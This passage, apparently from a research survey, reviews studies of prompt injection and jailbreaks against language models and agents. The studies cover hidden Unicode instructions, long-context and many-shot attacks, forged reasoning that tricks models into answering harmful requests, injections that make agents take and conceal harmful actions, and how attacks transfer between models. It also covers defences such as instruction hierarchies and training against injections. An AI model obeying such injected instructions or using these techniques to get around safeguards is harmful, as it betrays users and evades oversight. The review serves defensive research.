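Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce models' accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69), while the text's improbability under a model had no significant effect. Tokenizers split the same ciphertext into different numbers of tokens, so some models may have more tokens to decode than others.

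The trend comes from five models, all made by one company, and it has exceptions. On questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost about 25 percent of its accuracy, compared with 17 percent for Opus 4.5, because its normal score had risen so much. The losses also understate how often decoding failed, because a model that decoded nothing could still guess from the multiple-choice options, which were in plain text.

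The study measured what models could still do under a jailbreak, not whether they would comply with a harmful request. It is evidence that P(decoded) rises with capability, but it does not measure P(obeyed if decoded). In a preliminary test, an agent decoded its instruction once and did the rest of the task in plain text unless the researchers pushed it to stay in code. An attacker who only needs a model to decode a planted instruction therefore does not need one that can do the whole task in code.

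### Invisible characters and code tools

Some encodings are invisible on screen because they use characters that most software does not display. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many of these. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid instructions in trivia questions using two such encodings. Zero-width binary spells each letter as eight invisible characters, each standing for a 0 or a 1. Unicode Tags use one invisible character per letter, from a set that mirrors the ordinary keyboard characters.

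Each hidden instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer. Graves counted a response as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one. The experiment produced 8,308 outputs from five models, some with a tool for running Python code and some without. Hints ranged from none to full decoding rules. In the table, the two encoding columns combine runs with and without tools, the two tool columns combine both encodings, and all four combine every level of hint.

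| Model | Zero-width binary | Unicode Tags | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.2% | 43.3% | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.5% | 55.0% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 0.8% | 49.2% |

A tester using only Unicode Tags would have found GPT-5.2 almost immune, while one using only zero-width text would have found it slightly more vulnerable than Claude Opus 4. Graves concludes that OpenAI's models are more vulnerable to zero-width text and Anthropic's to Tags, but Claude Haiku 4.5 does not fit this pattern.

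Code tools made a large difference because a model can write a short program to decode the text. Without tools, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini both complied in 0.1 percent of cases. With tools, GPT-5.2 complied more than ten times as often as GPT-4o-mini. A developer can therefore raise P(decoded) by adding a code tool to an existing assistant, without changing the model.

GPT-5.2 complied in about 70 percent of cases with zero-width text, and Claude Opus 4 in 100 percent with Tags, but only when they had tools and the prompt included hints about the hidden characters. Without hints, no model complied in more than 1.1 percent of cases when it lacked tools, and rates ranged from 0 to 11 percent with tools. An attacker who controls only a web page can't add decoding rules to the system prompt. The hinted results are therefore best read as showing whether a model can decode the text, and the unhinted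 results as showing whether it will do so unprompted.

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, built a tool for teachers that uses Unicode Tags to hide an instruction in a homework assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the reply should end with a telltale code. They report that Claude models from versions 3 to 4 included the code in all twelve trials without hints, whereas Graves found almost no compliance without hints or tools.

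Several differences could explain the conflict. Aiersilan and colleagues used the Claude chat product, while Graves used the developer interface. The homework instruction was to add something harmless to the answer, whereas Graves's instruction contradicted the user's question. The homework ratings also draw partly on earlier public reports. Neither experiment isolates any of these factors, so a rate from one cannot be used as an estimate for the other.

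Aiersilan and colleagues also recorded separately whether each model received the hidden characters and whether it complied. Six of the thirteen configurations never produced the code. For the GPT-5 series, they infer that OpenAI removes the characters before the model receives them. If that also happens in the developer interface, it would explain GPT-5.2's near-zero score on Tags in Graves's experiment, even with a code tool, though Graves suspects the tokenizer. Qwen2.5-72B received the characters but never acted on them, while the larger and newer Qwen3-235B complied every time. Aiersilan and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's weaker ability to follow instructions, but it may also have failed to decode the text.

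Claude Opus 5 instead told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarised them, and said it had not acted on them. The model had clearly decoded the text, so its failure to comply is evidence of resistance.

### Text that needs a long context

A model can also miss an instruction in plain English if the text around it is too long for the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) lists limits from 8,000 tokens for Llama 3 8B to a million for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Huang and colleagues' prompts took roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, so they would not have fitted into Llama 3 8B's window.

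Some attacks depend on a large context window. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly. This became feasible only when developers enlarged the context window. Standard safety training tended to increase the number of examples an attacker needed, but did not stop the attack at every length. A model with a small window may therefore be safe from a long text only because it cannot read enough of it.

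Even when a document fits in the context window, models differ in how well they use information in the middle. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions that required inference dropped to nearly 50 percent when the relevant facts were in the middle of a long text. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained stable as texts grew longer.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, found that the same weakness can look like safety. They placed harmful requests at different points in about 20,000 tokens of harmless text. Qwen2.5-7B gave the fewest harmful answers when the request was near the middle, but it also refused least often there. It would have refused more if it had detected the request and declined it, and Shah and colleagues conclude that it often failed to detect the request. Moving the same request to the beginning made harmful answers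 more common, so a passage's position can change a text's effect even when the wording stays the same.

Long documents can also get a model to follow injected instructions it was trained to ignore. Attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B, which has had this training, succeed close to 0 percent of the time in benchmarks with short texts. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had it review 100 artificial research papers that contained an instruction to give a high rating, and one simple attack succeeded on all of them. The instructions were in plain English, so the low success rates on short texts can't have come from an inability to decode them.

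Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to length, because the injected instruction makes up only a small part of a long document. But their test also changed the attacker's goal. A reviewer has to give a rating anyway, so the injection only has to influence it, which may be easier than making a model abandon its task for an unrelated one.

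## Whether a model takes text as an instruction

A model can understand an instruction and still have no reason to carry it out. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two prompts in *Readable Before Actionable*. One asks the model to execute the request "Calculate 24 plus 76", and the other asks it to summarise a note containing the same words. The words are an instruction in the first prompt and data in the second, so the model has to tell which they are from who supplied them and what the user wants done with them.

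### Ranking the sources

Developers rank the sources of text to try to control which text a model takes as an instruction. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared language models to a computer that runs every program with full access to the system. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposed the same for models, with the system message outranking the user and the user outranking tool output. OpenAI later added a level for the application's developer, between the system and the user.

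Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the system. Then, for each role in turn:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model cannot satisfy both, so it ignores the user's request.

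The rule applies only when instructions conflict. Willison, in a blog post also called *The Instruction Hierarchy*, points out that this is deliberate, because some instructions in untrusted text are harmless and refusing all of them would make the model less useful. But an injection can also be compatible with every higher-priority instruction. For example, an instruction in a research paper to give it a high rating, as in *LongPIBench*, does not contradict a user's request for a review, so the rule, read literally, would allow the model to follow it.

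Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking. Each training task has a high-priority instruction, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, and a blank space for a lower-priority message. A second model without safety guardrails fills the space with a conflicting message, tests it on GPT-5-Mini, and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5-Mini gets a reward if its response still obeys the high-priority instruction. A short program checks this, because a model in training can learn to exploit a language model judge's mistakes.

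After the training, GPT-5-Mini resisted 94.1 percent of attacks on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1 percent. Against people who adapted their attacks to it, it resisted 88.2 percent, up from 63.8 percent. A model could also score well by refusing anything that mentions a password, so the training included harmless requests that looked forbidden. GPT-5-Mini did slightly worse in ordinary use, winning 66 percent of chat comparisons against o1, an older OpenAI model, down from 71 percent.

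Models may also learn some of the ranking from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that responses in chat logs nearly always follow the system message, so a model trained on them learns to give that role more weight. But this tendency is weak when instructions conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites one benchmark in which models performed much worse in these cases, and explaining the ranking in the prompt hardly helped. In another, models responded more to social signs of authority than to the ranking.

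### How a model identifies the speaker

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, propose that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. To test this, they built role probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, making five versions of each passage, each wrapped in the tags of a different role: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer and tool output. Because the words were identical in all five versions, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In real conversations, user messages have user tags and also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could learn either cue.

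They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning, compared with 83 percent with all tags removed and 85 percent with the whole conversation inside user tags. Similarly, on four open models, text written by real users still scored 76 to 88 percent as user text when it was inside tool tags, where an injected command would be.

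The probe was trained only on tags, so its response to style suggests that the model represents the two cues in much the same way. Ye and colleagues conclude that style outweighs tags when the two conflict. Their conclusion applies to genuine tags, which the attacker cannot change. An attacker who can forge a reserved token gains a further advantage, as the earlier experiments on chat markers showed.

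To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues added a forged passage to each of 313 harmful requests. The passage imitated a model's reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Six OpenAI models answered at most 4 percent of the plain requests. With the forgeries, they answered about 60 percent on average, ranging from 17 percent to more than 80 percent across models. Absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones, so the quality of the argument does not explain the result.

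A language model then rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose while keeping the argument, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's reasoning score for the forged passages fell from 79 to 29 percent. Changing sentence structure alone lowered the success rate to 26 percent, and replacing a single two-word phrase lowered it to 42 percent. A full rewrite changes many things at once, but these smaller edits make it more likely that the change in style caused the drop.

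The last experiment used ordinary injections against an agent. Gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. Ye and colleagues kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which explicitly labelled the text as coming from the user. They grouped 1,000 attempts by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. Attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time in the lowest group and 70 percent in the highest. The probe's score predicted success even after they controlled for the role claimed in the framing.

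This range may be specific to gpt-oss-20b. In a separate test, that model followed 26 percent of standard injections, while the other OpenAI models followed at most 2 percent.

### Whose style the text imitates

The forged reasoning imitates the style of particular models, so its effect depends on which model reads it. In gpt-oss-20b's chat template, reasoning begins immediately after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and gets a different token from a "The" in the middle of a sentence. Ye and colleagues found that the version without a space made the text register much more strongly as reasoning, while the version with a space did not. A model with a different tokenizer or template may not have this cue.

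Many models share other parts of the style. The attack worked unchanged on three models from Chinese developers: GLM-4.6 (92 percent), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84 percent) and MiniMax-M2 (74 percent). Ye and colleagues found the reasoning of several model families similar enough that one set of examples could work for most of them. A forgery should have less effect on a model whose reasoning reads very differently, but their tests do not include a clear example of such a model.

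Where text appears can also affect who the model seems to treat as the speaker. When Ye and colleagues put a correctly tagged system prompt after 100 tokens of other text, the probe gave it only a 5 percent probability of being a system message. Untagged text near the start scored far higher. They tested this only on gpt-oss-20b.

### Recognising an order and acting on it

A model can represent the difference between an order and data without using it to decide what to do. Yu and colleagues tested the representation and its use separately. They wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same commands appeared as orders or as data, with and without quotation marks. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and roles after training the probe. A classifier that saw only surface features such as length and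 punctuation scored 0.508, about the same as guessing.

The next experiment changed the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B, which processes text in 28 successive layers. At each layer, Yu and colleagues computed the average difference between the model's states for orders and for data, which they call the role direction. For 100 pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, they copied the part of the state along this direction from one run into the other. This never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82 to 98 percent of cases at layers 18 to 22. Probes could detect the role much earlier, and did so perfectly from layer 4 in an easier version of the probe test.

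The paired requests needed different tools, but both were genuine orders. The experiment therefore shows where the model is sensitive to an edit along the role direction, but not that the model normally uses this direction to decide whether to obey.

The role direction, which best separated orders from data in the clean test, was of little use for stopping attacks in 240 AgentDojo runs set in a Slack workspace. Attacks succeeded 34.6 percent of the time without any edit and 33.8 percent of the time when the state was reduced along the role direction. Yu and colleagues computed a second direction from the difference between runs where attacks had succeeded and runs where they had failed, and editing along it lowered the rate to 21.2 percent.

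Whether an edit worked also depended on how the text reached the model. A direction learned from simple tool outputs reduced the success rate of attacks through such outputs from 85.2 to 15.4 percent, but had little effect on attacks through Slack messages or stored memories.

These results qualify the role-confusion account. Ye and colleagues varied the wording around a command and found that the probe's score predicted whether the attack succeeded, but they did not change the model's internal state directly. The score might therefore only correlate with the cause of the model's behaviour. If a probe classifies a passage as data, that is weak evidence that the model will not act on it.

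### Are better instruction followers easier to hijack?

A model that follows its user's instructions better will plausibly also follow an attacker's better. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, tested three Llama models that had no special defence against injections. Llama-3.3-70B, the best at following instructions, had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison. One of the other two, Llama-3.1-70B, has the same number of parameters, so size alone can't explain the result. Chen and colleagues call this a proxy study because they had to assume that Meta trained all three in similar ways.

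Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, studied models that judge which documents best match a search query. They added an injection to the document that a model had not chosen, and counted how often the model switched to it. One type replaced the task by telling the model to pick that document, and the other redefined what counts as relevant. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, as a percentage of 4,096 comparisons between two documents, when the injection was at the end of the document.

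| Model | Task replaced | Relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5 | 91.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 70.9 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable, and the Gemma results mostly support this. In the Qwen3 family, however, the smallest model was the easiest to hijack when the injection replaced the task, and it was far easier to hijack than the next two sizes when the injection redefined relevance.

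Some of the low scores reflect a lack of ability. Without any attack, Gemma-3-1B ranked documents worse than an ordinary keyword search, so it had little ranking ability for an attacker to exploit. But both versions of Flan-T5 ranked documents well, and attacks on them still succeeded only about 3 percent of the time on average. Yin and colleagues credit Flan-T5's different architecture, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. However, its training also differed from that of the other models, and the study did not separate the two factors.

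Yu and colleagues found that attack success did not rise steadily with model size in the older Qwen2.5 series. The rate was 32.1 percent for the 0.5B model, 37.5 percent for 1.5B, 37.1 percent for 3B, 47.0 percent for 7B and 42.5 percent for 14B. The drop from 7B to 14B is weak evidence against a general law that attack success rises with size, since a 4.5-point gap on 480 prompts could be chance and the researchers had compressed the 14B model to fit on their hardware. A comparison between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B is more informative. The two models are about the same size and both completed every harmless task, but attacks on the Llama model succeeded only 27.1 percent of the time.

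Differences between model families can be even larger. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in documents that models used to write compliance records. The attacks succeeded 89.7 percent of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 55.8 percent on GPT-4o and 10.7 percent on Claude Sonnet 5. The order would have been reversed if greater capability alone made models more vulnerable.

One reason for the mixed evidence is that instruction following can also help the defender. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured how often two Qwen2.5 models proposed the action an attacker wanted. With no defence, the rate was 67 percent for the 1.5B model and 86 percent for the 7B model. With a protective instruction added to the prompt, the smaller model's rate barely changed, at 65 percent, while the larger model's fell to 55 percent. The larger model followed both the attacker and the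 defender more readily, so the system prompt determined which model was safer.

### Training a model to leave instructions alone

Defensive training changes the model itself. Chen and colleagues start with an ordinary task, such as providing a recipe for an omelette, and insert an unrelated request into the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The original model supplies two training examples by answering each request separately. The recipe is the good response and the answer about yoga is the bad one. Training then increases this margin:

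Margin = log [π(good | x) ÷ π₀(good | x)] − log [π(bad | x) ÷ π₀(bad | x)]

Here x is the input with the injection, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to the same response. The comparison with π₀ discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The position of injections during training affects what a model learns. An earlier method, SecAlign, always put them at the end of the data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model trained this way ignored whichever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request, and sometimes returned nothing. It had learned to reject instructions based on their position rather than their source, because the two matched in its training data. It completed only 15.5 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5 percent when about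 half the injections were put at the beginning instead.

With the improved method, the attack success rate on Llama-3.3-70B fell from 53.8 to 0.5 percent on InjecAgent and from 14.7 to 1.9 percent on AgentDojo. The model could still understand instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked it to rewrite commands without carrying them out, it paraphrased them correctly 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the original model.

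The same training can make a stronger model safer than an untrained weaker one, even if the stronger model was less safe before. Before training, AgentDojo attacks succeeded 3.4 percent of the time on Qwen3-4B and 26.7 percent of the time on the larger and newer Qwen3.6-27B. After training, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B was 2.2 percent, lower than that of the untrained Qwen3-4B. A tester could not have predicted which model was safer from their capabilities alone.

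Chen and colleagues stress that their method does not solve prompt injection. They tested an attack that uses the target model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes an injection more effective. On 208 examples, this attack succeeded 20.7 percent of the time against the defended Llama-3.1-8B and 47.1 percent of the time against the defended Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 87.0 and 98.1 percent without the defence.

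## Which attacks carry over from one model to another

Attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial model, so they often develop an attack on one model and then try it on another. An attack transfers if it also succeeds on this second model, the target. For a source model A and a target model B, the transfer rate is

T(A → B) = attacks that work on both A and B ÷ attacks that work on A

A transfer matrix lists this rate for every pair of models, with sources in the rows and targets in the columns.

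If a tester uses B to screen text that A will read, T(A → B) is also the share of texts active on A that the test would catch. A tester could use one model in place of all the others if every rate in its column were near 100 percent.

### A contest against 13 models

The best evidence on agents comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8.

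In each scenario, a user gave the agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled one piece of the material the agent would read. The attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack.

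The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite these low rates, repeated attempts produced at least one success against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The rules favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers asked vendors to turn off their external filters, so the rates apply to the models, not to products built on them.

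Capability was a poor guide to robustness. Across the models, the correlation between attack success rate and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was −0.31, which could be due to chance with so few models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 percent on these questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. They add that an earlier contest with 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), had similar results.

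### Replaying the successful attacks

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran each once on every model that could process it. The table gives the share that succeeded.

| Attacks that had broken | On Claude Opus 4.5 | On other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | (source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
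| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the most robust model worked on all the other models, while attacks on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting some general weakness in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks are enough for the weaker models.

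The pattern may have other causes. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, and the matrix pools all scenarios. If those were the scenarios in which every model is easy to break, the 44 attacks would transfer well even if their wording were ordinary. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which the organisers acknowledge may inflate the rates.

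Attacks often failed when the researchers reran them on the model they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, the rerun succeeded at least half the time, about as often as for several weaker models. Some failures are to be expected because model outputs are partly random, so some attacks get into the collection by luck. A transfer rate of 50 percent in the matrix may therefore mean that an attack works as well on the target as on its source, since it may succeed on the source only half the time.

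Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with only small edits. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the successful attacks by similarity and found 63 nearly identical ones, all written by one participant, that had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. They all presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Because the participant changed a few words for each scenario, this is evidence that a template can be universal, which is a weaker claim than that a fixed text can be.

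Attacks that imitate a particular format may carry over less often. Planting fake reasoning was the most successful strategy in the contest. On replay, 27 percent of these attacks succeeded, compared with roughly 30 percent for forged markers and forged messages. The difference is small, but Dziemian and colleagues think it could be because models write their reasoning in different formats.

### How much of the asymmetry is arithmetic

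*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in a simpler experiment. It tested six models on the same 630 combinations, pairing each of 18 ordinary tasks on copies of six popular websites with each of 35 injections. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. The table compares each of the other five models with DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable.

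| Model | Successful attacks (of 630) | Share that also worked on DeepSeek-R1 | Share of DeepSeek-R1's 273 that worked on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 88.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 76.9% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 83.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 76.0% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 76.0% | 53.5% |

Korgul and colleagues infer that an attacker should develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. But part of the asymmetry follows from the definition of the transfer rate. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both fell for the same 71 attacks, which are 88.8 percent of GPT-5's 80 and 26.0 percent of DeepSeek-R1's 273. Whenever all models face the same attacks,

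T(A → B) ÷ T(B → A) = ASR(B) ÷ ASR(A)

so the ratio between the two directions contains no information beyond the models' success rates.

DeepSeek-R1 fell for 43 percent of all 630 attacks, but for twice that share of the 80 that fooled GPT-5. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, the two shares would be about the same. The type of injection explains some of the difference. Buttons worked far better than links on both models, and 77 of the 80 attacks that fooled GPT-5 used them. If half of the 630 attacks used buttons, this alone would raise the expected overlap to about 59 percent. The other 30 points must come from something else the attacks have in common, such as the task or the wording.

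Comparing two source models on the same target also avoids the arithmetic. Of the attacks that fooled GPT-5, 90 percent also fooled Claude Sonnet 3.7, compared with 39 percent of those that fooled DeepSeek-R1. In the Arena, at least 44 percent of the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also worked on Sonnet 4.5, while only 1 percent of those that broke Qwen3 VL did. Attacks that break a robust model therefore seem to be stronger, though the doubts about scenarios still apply.

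### Strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to predict which jailbreaks would transfer. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and ran the 10,329 prompts ten times on each of 20 open models. A judge scored every response from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A jailbreak prompt's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest.

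They measured how similar two models are with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that the model represents most similarly, and recorded each as a link. If G_A and G_B are the sets of links for the two models,

Similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| ÷ |G_A ∪ G_B|

which is 1 if the models agree about every prompt's neighbours and 0 if they never agree. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on what the models refuse.

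Across the 190 pairs of models, the more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Highly similar models never showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score does not guarantee that an attack that works on one model will fail on the other.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar through distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The training data consisted of the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and some of the student's own refusals, which were included to preserve its safety training. In one of the three pairs, with Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, strong jailbreaks on the student became more likely to work on the teacher,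 even though the training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

The distillation experiment is better evidence of a cause than the correlation, but distillation also changes the student's style and much else. The rise in transfer did not closely follow the rise in similarity during training, so the experiment does not show that similar representations alone caused the rise in transfer.

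Two models trained the same way do not break on exactly the same prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took the tenth of prompts on which one model was most vulnerable and measured how much of this vulnerability carried over to another. The ratio averaged 0.994 for the most closely related pairs, 0.931 for other pairs with the same training recipe, and 0.918 for pairs with different recipes. In these experiments, most of the vulnerability carried over, and sharing a recipe made little difference. Because the ratios are averaged over many prompts, two models can still differ greatly on a single prompt.

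### Strings found by automatic search

Most attacks in the Arena were readable text. Another kind of attack uses suffixes, which are short, mostly meaningless strings. A program finds them by using a model's weights to test which tokens make the attack more likely to succeed.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models and asked why some also work on requests for which the program had not optimised them. Their explanation uses the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. If v is this direction and a is the model's internal state at the end of the request, then

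Push = (a without the suffix) · v − (a with the suffix) · v

A large push means that the suffix makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one to the model. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by 4 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests had only a small effect. When Ball and colleagues changed the search to favour a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4 to at most 2.1 percent of 40,000 combinations. It fell again when they gave push too much weight.

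In tests of transfer between two of the models, suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen2.5 much more often than suffixes from Qwen2.5 worked on Llama. Push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few attacks succeeded in the other direction to tell whether it did there too.

Suffixes seem to transfer poorly to commercial models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised injections on Qwen3-4B and replayed the successful ones on other models. These injections worked about 22 to 36 percent of the time on other Qwen3 models, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best rate outside the Qwen3 family was 7.7 percent, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readable attacks from Qwen3 VL also reached only 1 percent on Sonnet 4.5 in the Arena, so the weak source model may be as good an explanation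 for the low rates as the search method. The results therefore don't establish that searched strings are more specific to a model family than readable attacks are.

Optimising an attack too much against one model may reduce its transfer to others. *JailBound* (2026) compared two sets of prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B and found that the set tuned more aggressively to that model transferred less. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it succeeded 34.1 percent of the time, compared with 48.3 percent for the other set. This qualifies the finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better, since an attack can be strong on its source model for reasons specific to that model.

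### Attacks on the input and on the representation

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation. Models trained on similar data learn to respond similarly to inputs, but they can represent those inputs very differently internally. An attack that changes the input may therefore transfer to another model, while one that changes the internal representation usually will not.

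They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as f(x) = w · φ(x). A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two transformations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to x affects them equally. Now add a disturbance δ to the representation instead:

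Effect on the first network = w · δ

Effect on the second network = w · Qδ

If Q is a random rotation, the second effect is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt. For the δ that does the most damage to the first network, the second effect is typically about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first effect. With H = 4,096, that is just over 1 percent.

Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 vectors to jailbreak one language model, then fed them directly into other models with representations of the same size. The vectors almost never worked there. Text suffixes optimised on two models that accept both images and text succeeded on between 0 and 100 percent of requests to 14 other models.

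A document normally supplies characters rather than vectors, so its author is limited to the kind of attack that can transfer. The proof does not show that such an attack will transfer, because real models don't compute identical functions. It is less certain whether attacks using images embedded in a document can transfer. Earlier studies failed to transfer optimised image jailbreaks between models, and Gupta and colleagues argue that these models treat an image much like a change to their internal representation. They did get image jailbreaks to transfer, but only between models whose representations were closely aligned. Testing such an image on one model and finding no problem therefore gives little evidence of how another model will respond to it.

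### Strings that work on one model only

Some researchers have tried to prevent transfer, because a text that affects only one model can identify it. The method in *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) is meant to help companies find out whether an app secretly runs on their model. (TRAP stands for Targeted Random Adversarial Prompt and is unrelated to the web-agent benchmark of the same name.) The company asks the app for a random number and adds a suffix optimised to make its own model return a number chosen in advance. Other models should return a different number.

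With four-digit numbers, the method recognised Llama-2-7B-chat in 95.2 percent of trials, Vicuna-7B in 97.0 percent and Guanaco-7B in all of them. The false positive rate, the share of answers from other models that contained the chosen number, was at most 0.2 percent. When a suffix worked on one of these 7B models, the 13B version of the same model never returned the number.

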